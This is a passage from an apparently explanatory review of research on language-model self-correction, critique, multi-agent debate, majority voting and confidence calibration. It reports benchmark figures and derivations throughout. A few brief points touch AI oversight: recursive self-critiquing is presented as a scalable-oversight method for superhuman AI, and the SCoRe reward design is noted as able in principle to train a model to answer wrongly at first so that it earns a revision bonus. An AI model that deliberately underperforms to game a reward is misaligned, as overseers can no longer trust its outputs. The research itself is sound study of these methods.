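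Gemini 3 Pro's repair-to-damage ratio was almost as high as Mistral Large's, but it gained only one point because 84% of its first answers were already right. DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy on HLE rose only because so few of its first answers were right. It changed 17 of those 27 right answers to wrong ones. If the questions had five options each, replacing every answer with a random guess would also have given an accuracy of about 20%.

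SAT probably suits self-correction because checking a solution is a different and much easier task than finding one. The model only has to check each clause. To test whether this holds more widely, Stav and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate how easy it is to verify answers in each of BBEH's 23 subtasks. The rank correlation between these ratings and the average gain from revision was 0.65. Object counting and word sorting, which are easy to check, gained 10.1 and 7.9 points, while movie recommendation lost 4.3.

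Gains also correlated with the amount of reasoning a subtask needs (0.54), so ease of checking isn't the whole explanation. Logic puzzles about who lives in which house gained the most, 16.2 points, although the two judges rated them as fairly hard to verify. Each subtask had only about 40 questions per model, so the gain for any one subtask is imprecise.

Some of the improvement on SAT may come from a difference between the prompts. Stav and colleagues checked that the revision prompt didn't reveal labels or add constraints to the problem, but only that prompt included an instruction to check each clause one by one. Adding the same instruction to the first prompt might have reduced the improvement, so the comparison is still unequal, though less so than the ones Kamoi and colleagues criticized.

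The study also doesn't compare revision with sampling. A rough calculation suggests that revision on SAT did more than give Mistral Large a second try. If random samples were as accurate as its first answers, two samples would include a correct one for at most $1 - 0.654^2 \approx 57\%$ of the problems, less than the 65% it reached after revision. However, a revision that checks every clause in writing may use as many tokens as several short answers. For SAT, a simple program could also check each sample and return the first one that works. The gains on BBEH are much smaller, and a majority vote using the same number of tokens might match or beat them.

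### Blind spots

A critique often fails because it comes from the same model that wrote the answer. Tayal and colleagues conclude from earlier work that self-correction gets worse when the model critiquing an answer has the same blind spots as the model that wrote it. If a model calculates the average speed of a round trip by averaging the two speeds, it will probably use the same rule to check the answer. And if it lacks a fact, rereading the answer won't supply it. Critique is therefore likely to be least useful for errors the model makes consistently, which sampling also fails to detect.

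A model may also fail to correct an error that it does have the knowledge to fix. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by putting the same mistake in two places. In one condition, the mistake was part of the user's message, such as a claim that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, it was at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continued from there. The blind spot is the relative loss of accuracy in the second condition:

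$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after its own mistake}}{\text{accuracy after the user's mistake}}$$

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the mistake is the user's and 20% of the time when the mistake is its own, its blind spot is 75%, the relative drop in accuracy. Tsui found an average blind spot of 64.5% across 14 open models that don't use long reasoning. The mistakes ranged from trivial ones to faulty steps in longer mathematical solutions.

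The likely cause is the training data. In five common sets of instruction-tuning examples, the median answer contained no words such as "wait" or "hold on", which often introduce a correction. In two sets written by reasoning models, the median answer contained 30 and 170 of them. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these sets reduced its blind spot by 76%. Adding "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89% on average, without any training. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

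Tsui inserted the errors, and many were easy to correct, so these results don't mean that models can fix 64.5% of their real mistakes when someone points them out. When models saw their own natural errors in a user's message, they corrected only 4.3–10.8% of them. If revision repaired 10.8% of wrong answers, a model that started at 80% accuracy would improve only if revision damaged fewer than 2.7% of its right answers. Every test case also contained a mistake, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer.

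The Self-Refine loop avoids part of this problem because it presents the answer in a new prompt instead of having the model continue its own reply. But the loop can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

### Needless revision and giving way

Some models change their answers whether or not the answers are wrong. Stav and colleagues saw this in Codenames, a word game in which one player gives a one-word clue to lead a partner to certain words and away from others. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in 98.7% of turns when asked to reconsider, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite changed 85% of its clues, but its score rose from 1.20 to 1.29, so a very high revision rate doesn't prove that the revisions are bad. It is still a reason to check the prompt.

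Asking a model to check its answer can also make it abandon a correct one. Kumar and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash solve competition problems from the MATH dataset, then told it that there might be an error in its solution. Accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4%, because the model changed 30% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected only 10% of its wrong ones. If those rates held over repeated requests, its accuracy would fall towards 24%.

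With Self-Refine's prompts, the same model damaged only 8% of its right answers, and its accuracy fell by one point. The procedures differ in more than one way, so the hint about an error may not explain the whole difference. But a model may well treat it as evidence that its answer is wrong, much as suggestions affect its confidence in a claim. A neutral prompt should at least allow for the possibility that the answer is correct. Stav and colleagues' critique prompt for BBEH did this by telling the model not to assume that the answer was either right or wrong. But neutral wording isn't enough, because Claude Haiku 4.5 still damaged 38% of its right answers on the multiple-choice questions.

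Another way to limit the damage is to revise an answer only when the samples disagree, because the break-even ratio is lower for groups of questions with lower accuracy.

### Training a model to revise

Training may produce good repair and damage rates even if prompting can't. A simple approach is to train the model to imitate examples in which a right answer follows a wrong one. Kumar and colleagues found that a model trained this way on a fixed set of mistakes got better at correcting those but worse at correcting new ones it made itself. They also found that models learned to leave their answers alone. When the examples included right answers that should stay the same, one version stopped changing the correctness of any answer, so both rates were zero.

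Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, has a similar problem. On the training questions, a model can earn the full reward by giving the best possible first answer and then repeating it. SCoRe, the method that Kumar and colleagues developed, tries to prevent this in two stages:

1. Reward only the second answer, and penalize the model if its first answers move away from those of the original model. This forces it to improve through revision.
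2. Reward both answers, and add a bonus to the second equal to $\alpha(r_2 - r_1)$. Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus.

With $\alpha = 2$, the total reward is 3 for a wrong answer followed by a right one, 2 for two right answers, 0 for two wrong ones and −1 for a right answer followed by a wrong one. Changing a right answer to a wrong one therefore earns less than getting both wrong. In principle, the bonus could also train the model to get its first answer wrong, but on MATH the first answers became more accurate.

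The table shows results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 MATH problems, with the rates calculated from the published shares.

| Method | First answer | After revision | Repair rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 10% | 30% |
| Self-Refine prompts | 52.8% | 51.8% | 7% | 8% |
| Training on pairs of wrong and right answers | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11% | 7% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 15% | 2% |

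With SCoRe, the model mainly learned not to change correct answers. The damage rate fell by more than 90%. The repair rate rose by about half, but the model still left 85% of its wrong answers uncorrected.

Much of the higher final accuracy also came from better first answers. A version that Kumar and colleagues trained to answer only once reached 61.8%, and SCoRe's second answer was only 2.6 points more accurate than that. Revision did help when combined with voting. With 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote over independent samples raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while drawing 16 samples, revising each once and then voting raised it by 10.5 points.

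Xi and colleagues trained a separate critic and left the model that writes and revises the answers unchanged. When they rewarded the critic only for the correctness of the revised answer, it became too cautious, and the revisions made few right answers wrong but corrected few additional wrong ones. When they gave the largest reward for turning a wrong answer into a right one, the critic became too aggressive, and the revisions corrected more wrong answers but made no fewer right answers wrong. In both cases, the critic got better at recognizing one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at recognizing the other.

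Critique-RL first rewards the critic for correctly judging whether the answer is right, then adds a reward for a successful revision while keeping the first. With Qwen2.5-7B on MATH, accuracy was 45.7% without a critic, 51.8% with a critic trained on example critiques and 58.4% with Critique-RL. The Critique-RL critic judged answers correctly 85% of the time, compared with 68% for the critic trained on examples.

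A single round of answer, critique and revision with this critic also beat a majority vote over 12 answers from a version of the model that Xi and colleagues had trained directly on mathematics, 58.4% to 56.8%. This is a harder test than most such comparisons, although the critic had itself been trained on labelled problems. The gain was smaller when a stronger model, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, wrote the answers, with accuracy on 500 MATH problems rising from 84.6% to 86.6%.

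Training with critiques can also improve a model's first answers. *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method called Critique-GRPO. The model samples several answers to a question. If all are wrong, it uses critiques to revise them, then learns from the original answers and a selection of the revised ones. Qwen3-8B averaged 68.1% on eight benchmarks after training with its own critiques, compared with 63.8% after similar training without critiques. These scores are for single answers, so using the trained model requires no extra calls.

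Zhang and colleagues also found that the repair rate depends heavily on what the critique contains. They tested questions that a trained version of Qwen2.5-7B had failed in all four attempts. When told only that its solution was wrong, the model produced a valid revision in 2% of cases. A step-by-step critique raised this to 36%. A correct verdict prevents needless changes, but repairing a hard error usually requires a critique that locates it.

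All three training methods use correct answers during training, but not afterwards. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, tested how much a model can improve by training on its own verdicts instead. The task was to solve logic puzzles in which some people always lie and the others always tell the truth. Gemma 3 4B improved from 31.0% to at most 44.8% this way, compared with 53.3% when it trained with correct labels. The 12-billion-parameter version, which critiqued and revised its answers over several turns to produce the training data, did nearly as well as it did with correct labels (52.8% against 53.6%). The 1-billion-parameter version barely improved in a simpler test without revision, from 7.8% to 8.4%, probably because its verdicts were too unreliable to learn from.

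## Recursive critique of several candidate answers

Comparing two answers can help a critic find mistakes, because the point where the solutions diverge is a likely place for an error. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) built a procedure from such comparisons in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. They started from the common assumption that checking a solution is easier than producing one, and proposed that checking a critique should likewise be easier than writing one, and so on at every further level. Their goal was to help people supervise AI systems on tasks that are too hard for the people themselves, but a model can also use the procedure to critique its own answers recursively.

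### The protocol and its cost

Every critic gives its own answer to the original question as well as comments on what it has read:

1. Two independent attempts produce two answers, each with its reasoning.
2. A first-order critique compares the two answers, explains which reasoning holds up and gives a final answer. It may reject both.
3. A second-order critique reads the question, both answers and two first-order critiques of them, then gives a final answer.
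4. A third-order critique also reads two second-order critiques.

A first-order critique therefore needs three outputs (two answers and the critique), a second-order critique needs five, and a third-order critique needs seven. Wen and colleagues treat each output as equal to one answer, so they estimate that these critiques take about as much effort as 3, 5 and 7 answers.

This leaves out the growing amount of text each critic has to read. The table shows how many times critics read an earlier answer or critique.

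| Highest order | Outputs written | Earlier outputs read |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 2 |
| Second | 5 | 8 |
| Third | 7 | 18 |

For each independent sample, the model reads only the question. If all outputs have the same length and reading a token costs a fifth as much as writing one, a third-order critique costs as much as 10.6 samples. The simpler estimate works better for people, since the average time per question in the mathematics test described below was about 15 minutes at every order.

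Extra answers usually raise accuracy through voting alone, so the fair baseline is again a vote among answers that uses the same amount of compute. Wen and colleagues also compared each critique with votes among lower-order critiques, which isolates the value of recursion. For example, the compute needed for one third-order critique is enough to collect five first-order critiques of the same two answers and take a vote among them.

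### People as critics

The human experiments involved 32 participants with bachelor's degrees and five tasks of 64 multiple-choice questions each. On mathematics questions from the Gaokao, China's university entrance examination, single answers were right 66.3% of the time. Accuracy rose to 82.5% for first-order critiques, 90.6% for second-order critiques and 93.8% for third-order critiques. Voting among seven answers was 85.9% accurate, so voting alone would have produced about 20 of the 27.5 points gained.

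The table compares second-order critiques with votes at the same estimated cost, for all five tasks.

| Task | One answer | Vote of five answers | Vote of three first-order critiques | One second-order critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 55.8% | 60.8% | 60.9% |
| Gaokao mathematics | 66.3% | 81.8% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Gaokao Chinese | 71.6% | 79.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure reasoning | 65.0% | 78.1% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
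| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 83.6% | 84.9% | 85.9% |

Second-order critiques beat the vote among answers on every task. Their lead over a vote among first-order critiques was much smaller, at most four points and close to zero on two tasks. One question is worth 1.6 points, so most of these leads amount to one or two questions. Comparing answers clearly helped people, but the evidence that recursion helped them further is weaker. That evidence is strongest for third-order critiques, which Wen and colleagues tested on two tasks. These beat the best vote among lower-order critiques by 2.6 points in mathematics and 3.9 in English.

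People also judged Qwen2.5-72B's answers to mathematics questions that most of these people found too hard. Working alone, they got 43.8% right, while the model got 63.3%. When they compared two of the model's answers, they got 68.8%. Judging the model's first-order critiques raised this to 70.3%, but judging its second-order critiques lowered it to 65.6%. Wen and colleagues don't report a vote among the model's answers for this experiment, so the results don't show that human judgement was the best use of the effort.

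### Models as critics

When models wrote both the answers and the critiques, critiques of every order were mostly no more accurate than the first answers. Wen and colleagues also analyzed the questions that a model had answered correctly in at least one but fewer than seven of ten runs. The table gives the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-14B on these harder questions. GPQA is a set of science questions written by experts.

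| Model and questions | One answer | Vote of seven | First-order | Second-order | Third-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, TruthfulQA | 24.7% | 22.6% | 40.0% | 34.7% | 37.3% |
| Gemma, MATH | 22.8% | 19.9% | 26.1% | 26.9% | 27.3% |
| Gemma, GPQA | 19.7% | 16.2% | 24.4% | 22.6% | 22.6% |
| Qwen, TruthfulQA | 25.7% | 22.4% | 39.6% | 37.9% | 38.7% |
| Qwen, MATH | 31.7% | 31.2% | 34.6% | 35.2% | 35.9% |
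| Qwen, GPQA | 22.1% | 19.6% | 23.8% | 23.3% | 24.3% |

The choice of questions puts voting at a disadvantage in this comparison with critiques, which seem to beat it easily. Voting favors the most common answer, so it helps when that answer is right and hurts when it is wrong. Selecting questions with low accuracy removes many of the cases in which voting helps.

Suppose a test has only two possible answers per question. Each sample is right with probability 0.8 on two thirds of the questions and 0.3 on the rest. A majority vote over seven samples raises accuracy from 80% to 97% on the easier questions and lowers it from 30% to 13% on the harder ones. Overall, accuracy rises from 63% to 69%. But a researcher who keeps only questions with single-sample accuracy below 70% would find that voting lowers accuracy.

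Voting can still raise overall accuracy on a hard test if it gains more on some questions than it loses on others. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting hurts small models on most hard science problems. But on one group of 151 problems, voting over 64 answers raised a Llama model's overall accuracy from 25% to 30% and hardly changed a Qwen model's.

The selection affects the comparison between orders of critique less directly, and that comparison gives little evidence that recursion helps. Almost all the improvement comes from the first critique. On TruthfulQA, higher-order critiques did worse than the first for both models.

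### What a critic has to add

Wen and colleagues also broke down the results by whether the two inputs were right, which helps to explain why recursion added so little.

| Critic | Both inputs right | One right, one wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, first-order | 64.3% | 42.3% | 13.6% |
| Gemma, second-order | 89.8% | 46.5% | 4.8% |
| Gemma, third-order | 92.8% | 51.1% | 2.7% |
| Qwen, first-order | 98.4% | 55.5% | 1.1% |
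| Qwen, second-order | 97.1% | 55.7% | 1.6% |
| Qwen, third-order | 98.9% | 52.3% | 1.3% |

When one input was right and the other wrong, the critics were right 42–56% of the time, about as often as picking one at random. When both inputs were wrong, they found the right answer only 1–14% of the time.

A simple model shows what this implies. Let $p$ be the probability that a sample answers a particular question correctly, and $d$ the probability that the critic is right when exactly one of two samples is right. Assume that the critic always accepts two right answers and never corrects two wrong ones, which is roughly true of Qwen. Accuracy after one critique is then

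$$p' = p^2 + 2p(1-p)d = p + p(1-p)(2d-1)$$

If $d$ is 0.5, the last term is zero and the critique doesn't change average accuracy. With Qwen's first-order value of 0.555, accuracy on a question with $p = 0.5$ rises by less than three percentage points.

The same formula gives the condition for beating a vote of three, which requires the same number of outputs. On a question with two possible answers, a third sample matters only when the first two disagree, and it then settles the matter correctly with probability $p$. The vote is therefore equivalent to a critic with $d = p$, so a real critic beats it only if

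$$d > p$$

The critique beats the vote only if reading the two answers produces a better decision than answering the question afresh. With $d = 0.55$ and $p = 0.3$, the critique is correct 32% of the time and the vote 22%, but raising $p$ to 0.8 puts the vote ahead, at 90% to 82%. As with revising a single answer, it is harder for a critic to help when the first answers are more accurate.

Both first-order critiques are based on the same two answers, so they tend to make the same mistakes, and a second-order critic can't choose correctly between two critiques that are both wrong. Recursion also adds critics without adding candidate answers. If $p = 0.3$, two samples are both wrong 49% of the time, while seven are all wrong only 8% of the time, so a critic with a high $d$ would do better with more answers to choose from.

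Human critics seem to have depended less on the candidate answers. If people's errors were independent, at least one of two people would be right on about 89% of the Gaokao mathematics questions. The higher-order critiques reached 90.6% and 93.8% accuracy, so some critics probably found answers that neither person had given, although the differences are only a few questions. Different people also know different things, whereas all the critiques in the model experiments came from copies of the same model.

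The instructions for humans and models also differed. The human guidelines explicitly allowed critics to reject both answers and justify another. The model was instructed to identify which person's answer was correct, and the example in its prompt had one right answer. This may have discouraged the models from correcting two wrong answers, so the figures for that case could understate their ability to do so.

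### Why debate among copies may change nothing

In *multi-agent debate*, several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and then answer again. After a few rounds, they vote. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debates among five copies with a vote among the five initial answers on seven benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy was 72.1% for a single answer, 76.9% for the vote and 73.8% for the best kind of debate. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%. The vote was more accurate for both models and needed less computation, since two rounds of debate in which every copy answers again raise the total from 5 outputs to 15.

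Choi and colleagues explain this with a model of how a copy changes its mind. Each copy has a weight $\alpha_k$ for every possible answer $k$, and gives that answer with probability $\alpha_k/S$, where $S$ is the sum of the weights. After reading $n$ answers, it adds one to the weight of an answer each time that answer appears. If answer 1 is right and appears $c$ times, the copy's new probability of being right is

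$$p' = \frac{\alpha_1 + c}{S + n}$$

The other copies are right with the same average probability $p$, so the expected value of $c$ is $np$. Since $\alpha_1 = Sp$,

$$\mathbb{E}[p'] = \frac{Sp + np}{S+n} = p$$

Suppose a copy has a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so $p = 0.6$. It reads five answers, on average three of them right. The expected weights become 6 and 4, and the probability is still 0.6. A quantity whose expected next value equals its current value is a *martingale*. Some debates move towards the right answer and others away from it, but the average probability stays the same. In the experiments, the average accuracy of the five copies barely changed from round to round.

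Debate can make the final vote less accurate even if it leaves this average unchanged. If five independent answers to a two-option question are each right with probability 0.6, a majority vote is right 68% of the time. If the five copies first debate until they all agree, and their average accuracy stays the same, the vote is right only 60% of the time because their answers are no longer independent.

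The proof depends on three assumptions:

- A copy's peers are, on average, exactly as likely to be right as it is.
- Each copy counts the answers and ignores the reasoning behind them.
- A right answer is no more persuasive than a wrong one.

A critic that can detect errors violates the last two, because a sound derivation then carries more weight than a faulty one. In the earlier formula, this means $d > 0.5$. Choi and colleagues showed the potential of this with an artificial debate in which any copy that reached the right answer kept it. Average accuracy after five rounds rose from about 71% to 83%, but such a debate requires knowing the right answer. When they instead encouraged the copies to keep or adopt the majority answer, debate improved but still didn't beat the plain vote on average.

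Later work proposes more realistic ways to break the neutrality. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds each copy's private critique to the model and proves that expected accuracy rises if training makes the critique favour the truth. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) gives confident answers more weight, which helps if they are more likely to be right. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) assigns the copies different roles to favour corrections. These are proofs that a useful signal would help, but each method still needs evidence that its models produce one.

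Recursive critique could improve answers even without outside input. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) summarizes a proof by Shin that a discussion without such input can only lose information about the truth. That would follow if each later message depended only on earlier messages and chance, but a critic also rereads the question and can redo a calculation. Even if critiques added no information, a critic could still do better than a vote by using the reasoning in the candidate answers, which a vote ignores.

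### Choosing, combining and checking many candidates

Other methods give the model more than two candidates. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, put all the samples in one prompt and ask the model to select the most consistent one. This extends voting to summaries and other texts that rarely match word for word. In mathematics it only matched ordinary voting, as expected, since both methods look for agreement. Like voting, it can select a wrong answer when many samples contain the same error.

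*Recursive Self-Aggregation*, or RSA, combines candidates instead of selecting one. Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, describe the procedure:

1. Sample a population of $N$ solutions.
2. Draw $N$ random subsets of $K$ solutions each.
3. For each subset, ask the model to write one improved solution. These $N$ solutions form the new population.
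4. Repeat, and return a random member of the last population.

A solution with the wrong final answer may still contain correct steps, which the model can reuse. With $N = K = 1$, the procedure is ordinary self-refinement.

The main test used Qwen3-4B-Instruct with populations of 16, subsets of 4 and ten steps. The vote used about 160 samples, the same as the number of RSA generations. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions with 30 problems each, Reasoning Gym consists of puzzles, and SuperGPQA tests graduate-level knowledge.

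| Benchmark | One solution | Self-refinement | Majority vote | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 43.9% | 53.3% | 68.3% | 73.2% |
| HMMT 2025 | 27.2% | 39.2% | 35.0% | 47.6% |
| Reasoning Gym games | 53.9% | 65.5% | 65.2% | 69.0% |
| SuperGPQA | 41.9% | 43.5% | 48.2% | 47.4% |

RSA clearly beat the vote on HMMT, but not on SuperGPQA, where the answers depend more on recall. Both methods used the same number of generations, but RSA processed more tokens. After the first step, the model reads four earlier solutions before writing each new one, so it reads roughly four tokens for every one it writes. Extra samples for the vote might not have closed the gap on HMMT, because a vote this large has usually stopped improving.

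Venkatraman and colleagues also tracked the share of problems for which at least one solution in the population was right. In mathematics, this share stayed fairly stable while average accuracy rose towards it. RSA therefore seems mainly to spread right answers that are already in the population, which may be why a larger population eventually leads to better results. Wen and colleagues' procedure starts with only two answers, so it has far fewer right answers to spread.

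RSA also helped a stronger model, raising Gemini 3 Flash's score from 37.8% to 59.3% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles. But more steps aren't always better. On one group of Reasoning Gym tasks, Qwen's accuracy fell after five steps.

### Checking candidates one by one

Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, had Gemini 1.5 Pro sample 200 solutions per problem and check each one 50 times. In each check, the model rewrote the solution as a formal proof and searched it for errors. The method selected the solution with the highest share of positive verdicts. When the top solutions had nearly equal scores but different answers, the model compared them in pairs.

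This method can find a right answer that a vote would almost certainly discard. On one AIME problem, 124 of the 200 solutions gave the answer 1 and only one gave the correct answer, 601. The correct solution passed 98% of its checks, while those that answered 1 passed at most 36%. Across all 15 AIME problems, checking got 8 right, compared with 4 for a vote among 200 solutions. On 140 logic puzzles, checking got 97 right and voting got 75.

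The methods in these comparisons used very different amounts of compute. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the full procedure takes about 130 million output tokens per question, which cost $650 at the time. Even 1,000 solutions of the maximum length would take only about 8 million. But the extra tokens wouldn't have helped voting, which was no more accurate on AIME with 10,000 samples than with 50.

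The test is closer to fair when the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash does the checking, because the whole procedure then uses about as much compute as a vote among 500 answers. Zhao and colleagues don't report that vote for all the tests, but they do report votes among 200 and 1,000 answers.

| Test | Vote of 200 | Vote of 1,000 | Checking by Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (15 problems) | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| MATH (500) | 460 | 460 | 456 |
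| LiveBench mathematics (200) | 118 | 120 | 119 |
| LiveBench reasoning (140) | 75 | 73 | 84 |

Checking did better on AIME and the logic puzzles, but not on the two larger sets of mathematics problems. Each result comes from a single run, so the small differences mean little.

With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the checker, comparing candidates in pairs raised the MATH score from 457 to 467. Without these comparisons, the vote would have scored higher than the checker. *V1* (2026) also found that comparing solutions in pairs worked better than scoring each one separately when both methods used the same total number of calls.

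Zhao and colleagues also measured how well several other models could choose between a right and a wrong solution, which is $d$ in the earlier formula. They selected difficult pairs from their own experiments. The last column shows the results when a vote among five verdicts decides each choice.

| Model | One verdict | Vote of five verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.2% | 35.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56.1% | 61.2% |
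| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 80.0% | 89.1% |
| o1-preview | 84.5% | 92.0% |

The first two models were close to chance, like the critics in Wen and colleagues' study. The last two, both early reasoning models, did far better. Additional verdicts helped the models that were usually right and hurt GPT-4o, because a vote among critiques, like a vote among answers, amplifies a model's tendency to be right or wrong. All of these models are out of date, but the gap between the first two and the last two suggests that results for Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 may understate what critique can do with current reasoning models.

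### Equal-cost tests in 2026

Newer reasoning models may be better critics, but their first answers are also more accurate, which raises the standard that $d$ has to meet. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) makes one of the more careful comparisons. Its verifier checks the steps of a mathematical solution and either certifies the answer or declines to give one. It uses an average of 44,761 output tokens and 71,628 input tokens per problem, while a single sample from Qwen3-14B uses 5,284 output tokens and 795 input tokens. The verifier therefore uses as many tokens as about 8 samples if only output tokens count, or about 19 if input tokens count equally. Leaving out input tokens can thus understate a critic's compute relative to sampling by more than half.

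Over three runs, 92 of the verifier's 105 certified answers were right, or 87.6%. Accepting an answer only if all eight samples agreed took less compute and gave 29 right answers out of 35, or 82.9%. The verifier's lead amounts to fewer than two problems out of 35, and it depends on how samples without a readable answer are counted. Ignoring those samples, instead of counting them as disagreement, gave 38 right answers out of 41, or 92.7%, which is better than the verifier's result.

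A critic can also beat a vote simply because it is good at solving the problem itself. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) tests for this on questions about videos by having the verifier answer again without seeing the candidates. One strong verifier beat the vote but was almost as accurate without the candidates. A weaker verifier was far more accurate when choosing among candidates than when solving the problems alone, but it was still less accurate than the vote. No verifier beat the vote where the vote was already close to the best observed accuracy.

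*On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) had models rank 128 of their own solutions and separated the ranking errors into random variation and bias, meaning errors that persist when the model repeats its judgement. More computation steadily reduced the variation, but the bias levelled off. The paper extrapolates that bias would account for 91–99% of the remaining error for two models on three datasets. Some bias also remained when Gemini 3.1 Pro judged its own attempts at command-line tasks.

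This is a particular problem for recursive critique, because a second-order critique by the same model can correct a careless first critique but is likely to share any systematic preference for a wrong solution. None of these 2026 studies compares second- or third-order critiques with a vote that uses the same number of tokens. They suggest that a good critic can beat a vote on hard problems, but they don't show that critiquing its critiques adds anything.

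## Using the spread to answer, abstain, escalate or revise

Once a system has measured how much a model's answers vary, it can return the majority answer, decline the question, send it to a stronger model or ask for a revision. The best choice depends on how likely the answer is to be right, and the entropy of the answers doesn't give that probability directly.

### Turning entropy into a probability

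Dividing the entropy by its maximum, which depends on the number of samples, gives a number between 0 and 1, but this isn't the probability of being right. In Mudgal's tests of Gemma3-1B, semantic entropy was close to zero even though about half of the answers were wrong.

Labelled examples show how to act on a given spread of answers. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) drew five answers to each of 130 prompts from each of four models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The temperature was 0.7. The prompts were 50 GSM8K problems, 50 multiple-choice questions from MMLU (a test of 57 subjects) and 30 instructions with a constraint, such as writing about the weather without using digits. The researchers extracted a short final answer from each sample and computed the entropy of the five answers by exact matching, which requires no entailment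 model.

The table shows how often the majority answer was right across the 520 combinations of prompt and model. The last two rows are estimates from the published coverage and accuracy figures.

| Split of the five answers | Entropy (nats) | Cases | Majority answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 0 | 421 | 90.5% |
| Four to one | 0.50 | about 69 | about 45% |
| More divided | 0.67 or more | about 30 | about 20% |

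This table is already a crude calibration. If a new question resembles these, a unanimous answer has about a 90% chance of being right. With more possible entropy values, some rows would have too few examples, so researchers usually fit a curve instead. *Platt scaling* uses an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, $A$ and $B$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(A s + B)}}$$

Here $s$ is the entropy and $p$ is the estimated probability of being right. With $A = -4.9$ and $B = 2.25$, entropies of 0, 0.50 and 0.67 give probabilities of 0.90, 0.45 and 0.26. *Isotonic regression* fits a series of steps and requires only that the probability never rises as the entropy rises. If three-to-two splits were right more often than four-to-one splits, it would merge the two groups and assign their average accuracy to both.

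Isotonic regression can fit more complicated patterns, but it can also fit noise. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) compared calibration methods on three kinds of confidence score, including one based on semantic uncertainty. Platt scaling had the lowest error in five of six comparisons, while isotonic regression was unstable with few labelled examples. However, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) found in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* that isotonic regression often worked with as few as 50 examples when the scores came from token probabilities.

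Neither method can reveal unanimous errors, where every sampled answer is wrong in the same way. In Arana and colleagues' data, 40 of the 101 errors were unanimous, and the share was probably higher in mathematics and multiple choice. The constraint tasks account for 30 of the errors, and the published plots suggest that nearly all of those showed disagreement. If so, more than half of the 71 errors in mathematics and multiple choice were unanimous. Entropy had AUROCs of only 0.680 and 0.656 on those tasks. Its AUROC on the constraint tasks was 0.963, but there it was calculated from a program's verdicts on whether each text satisfied the constraint, and anyone who can run that program can already tell whether a text is acceptable.

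Arana and colleagues also report that exact-match entropy predicted errors as well as semantic entropy did. But their version of semantic entropy used exact matching too, so the comparison doesn't show whether clustering by meaning helps.

### When to decline a question

A calibrated probability makes it possible to weigh a right answer against a wrong one. Suppose that a right answer gains $G$, a wrong one loses $L$ and declining is worth zero. An answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected value of

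$$pG - (1-p)L$$

This is positive only if

$$p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

With $G = 1$ and $L = 4$, the system should answer only if the probability exceeds 0.8. In the table above, only the unanimous answers qualify. Answering all 520 questions would earn $419 - 4 \times 101 = 15$ points, while answering only the unanimous ones would earn $381 - 4 \times 40 = 221$.

If the penalty for a wrong answer is instead 19 points, the threshold is 0.95 and the system should decline every question, because even the unanimous answers are right only 90.5% of the time. A system that treated full agreement as certainty would give those answers and lose 379 points.

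If declining has its own value $D$, the threshold becomes $(L+D)/(G+L)$. With $G = 1$ and $L = 4$, passing the question to a person who adds an expected 0.5 points raises the threshold to 0.9. If refusing annoys the user enough to count as a one-point loss, the threshold falls to 0.6.

When the value of each outcome is fixed, a system can skip the conversion to probabilities and choose the entropy cutoff with the highest total value on labelled questions. Arana and colleagues found that every cutoff from 0 to 0.5 gave the same coverage and accuracy. These cutoffs all amount to answering only if the samples are unanimous, because five samples can't produce an entropy strictly between 0 and 0.50. The result therefore doesn't support their conclusion that the choice of cutoff needs little tuning.

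### Training a model to state its confidence

A calibrated entropy still requires several samples for every question. To avoid this, researchers have trained models to state a confidence that imitates it. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

1. Sample several answers to each training question, and compute the von Neumann entropy from the similarities between their embeddings.
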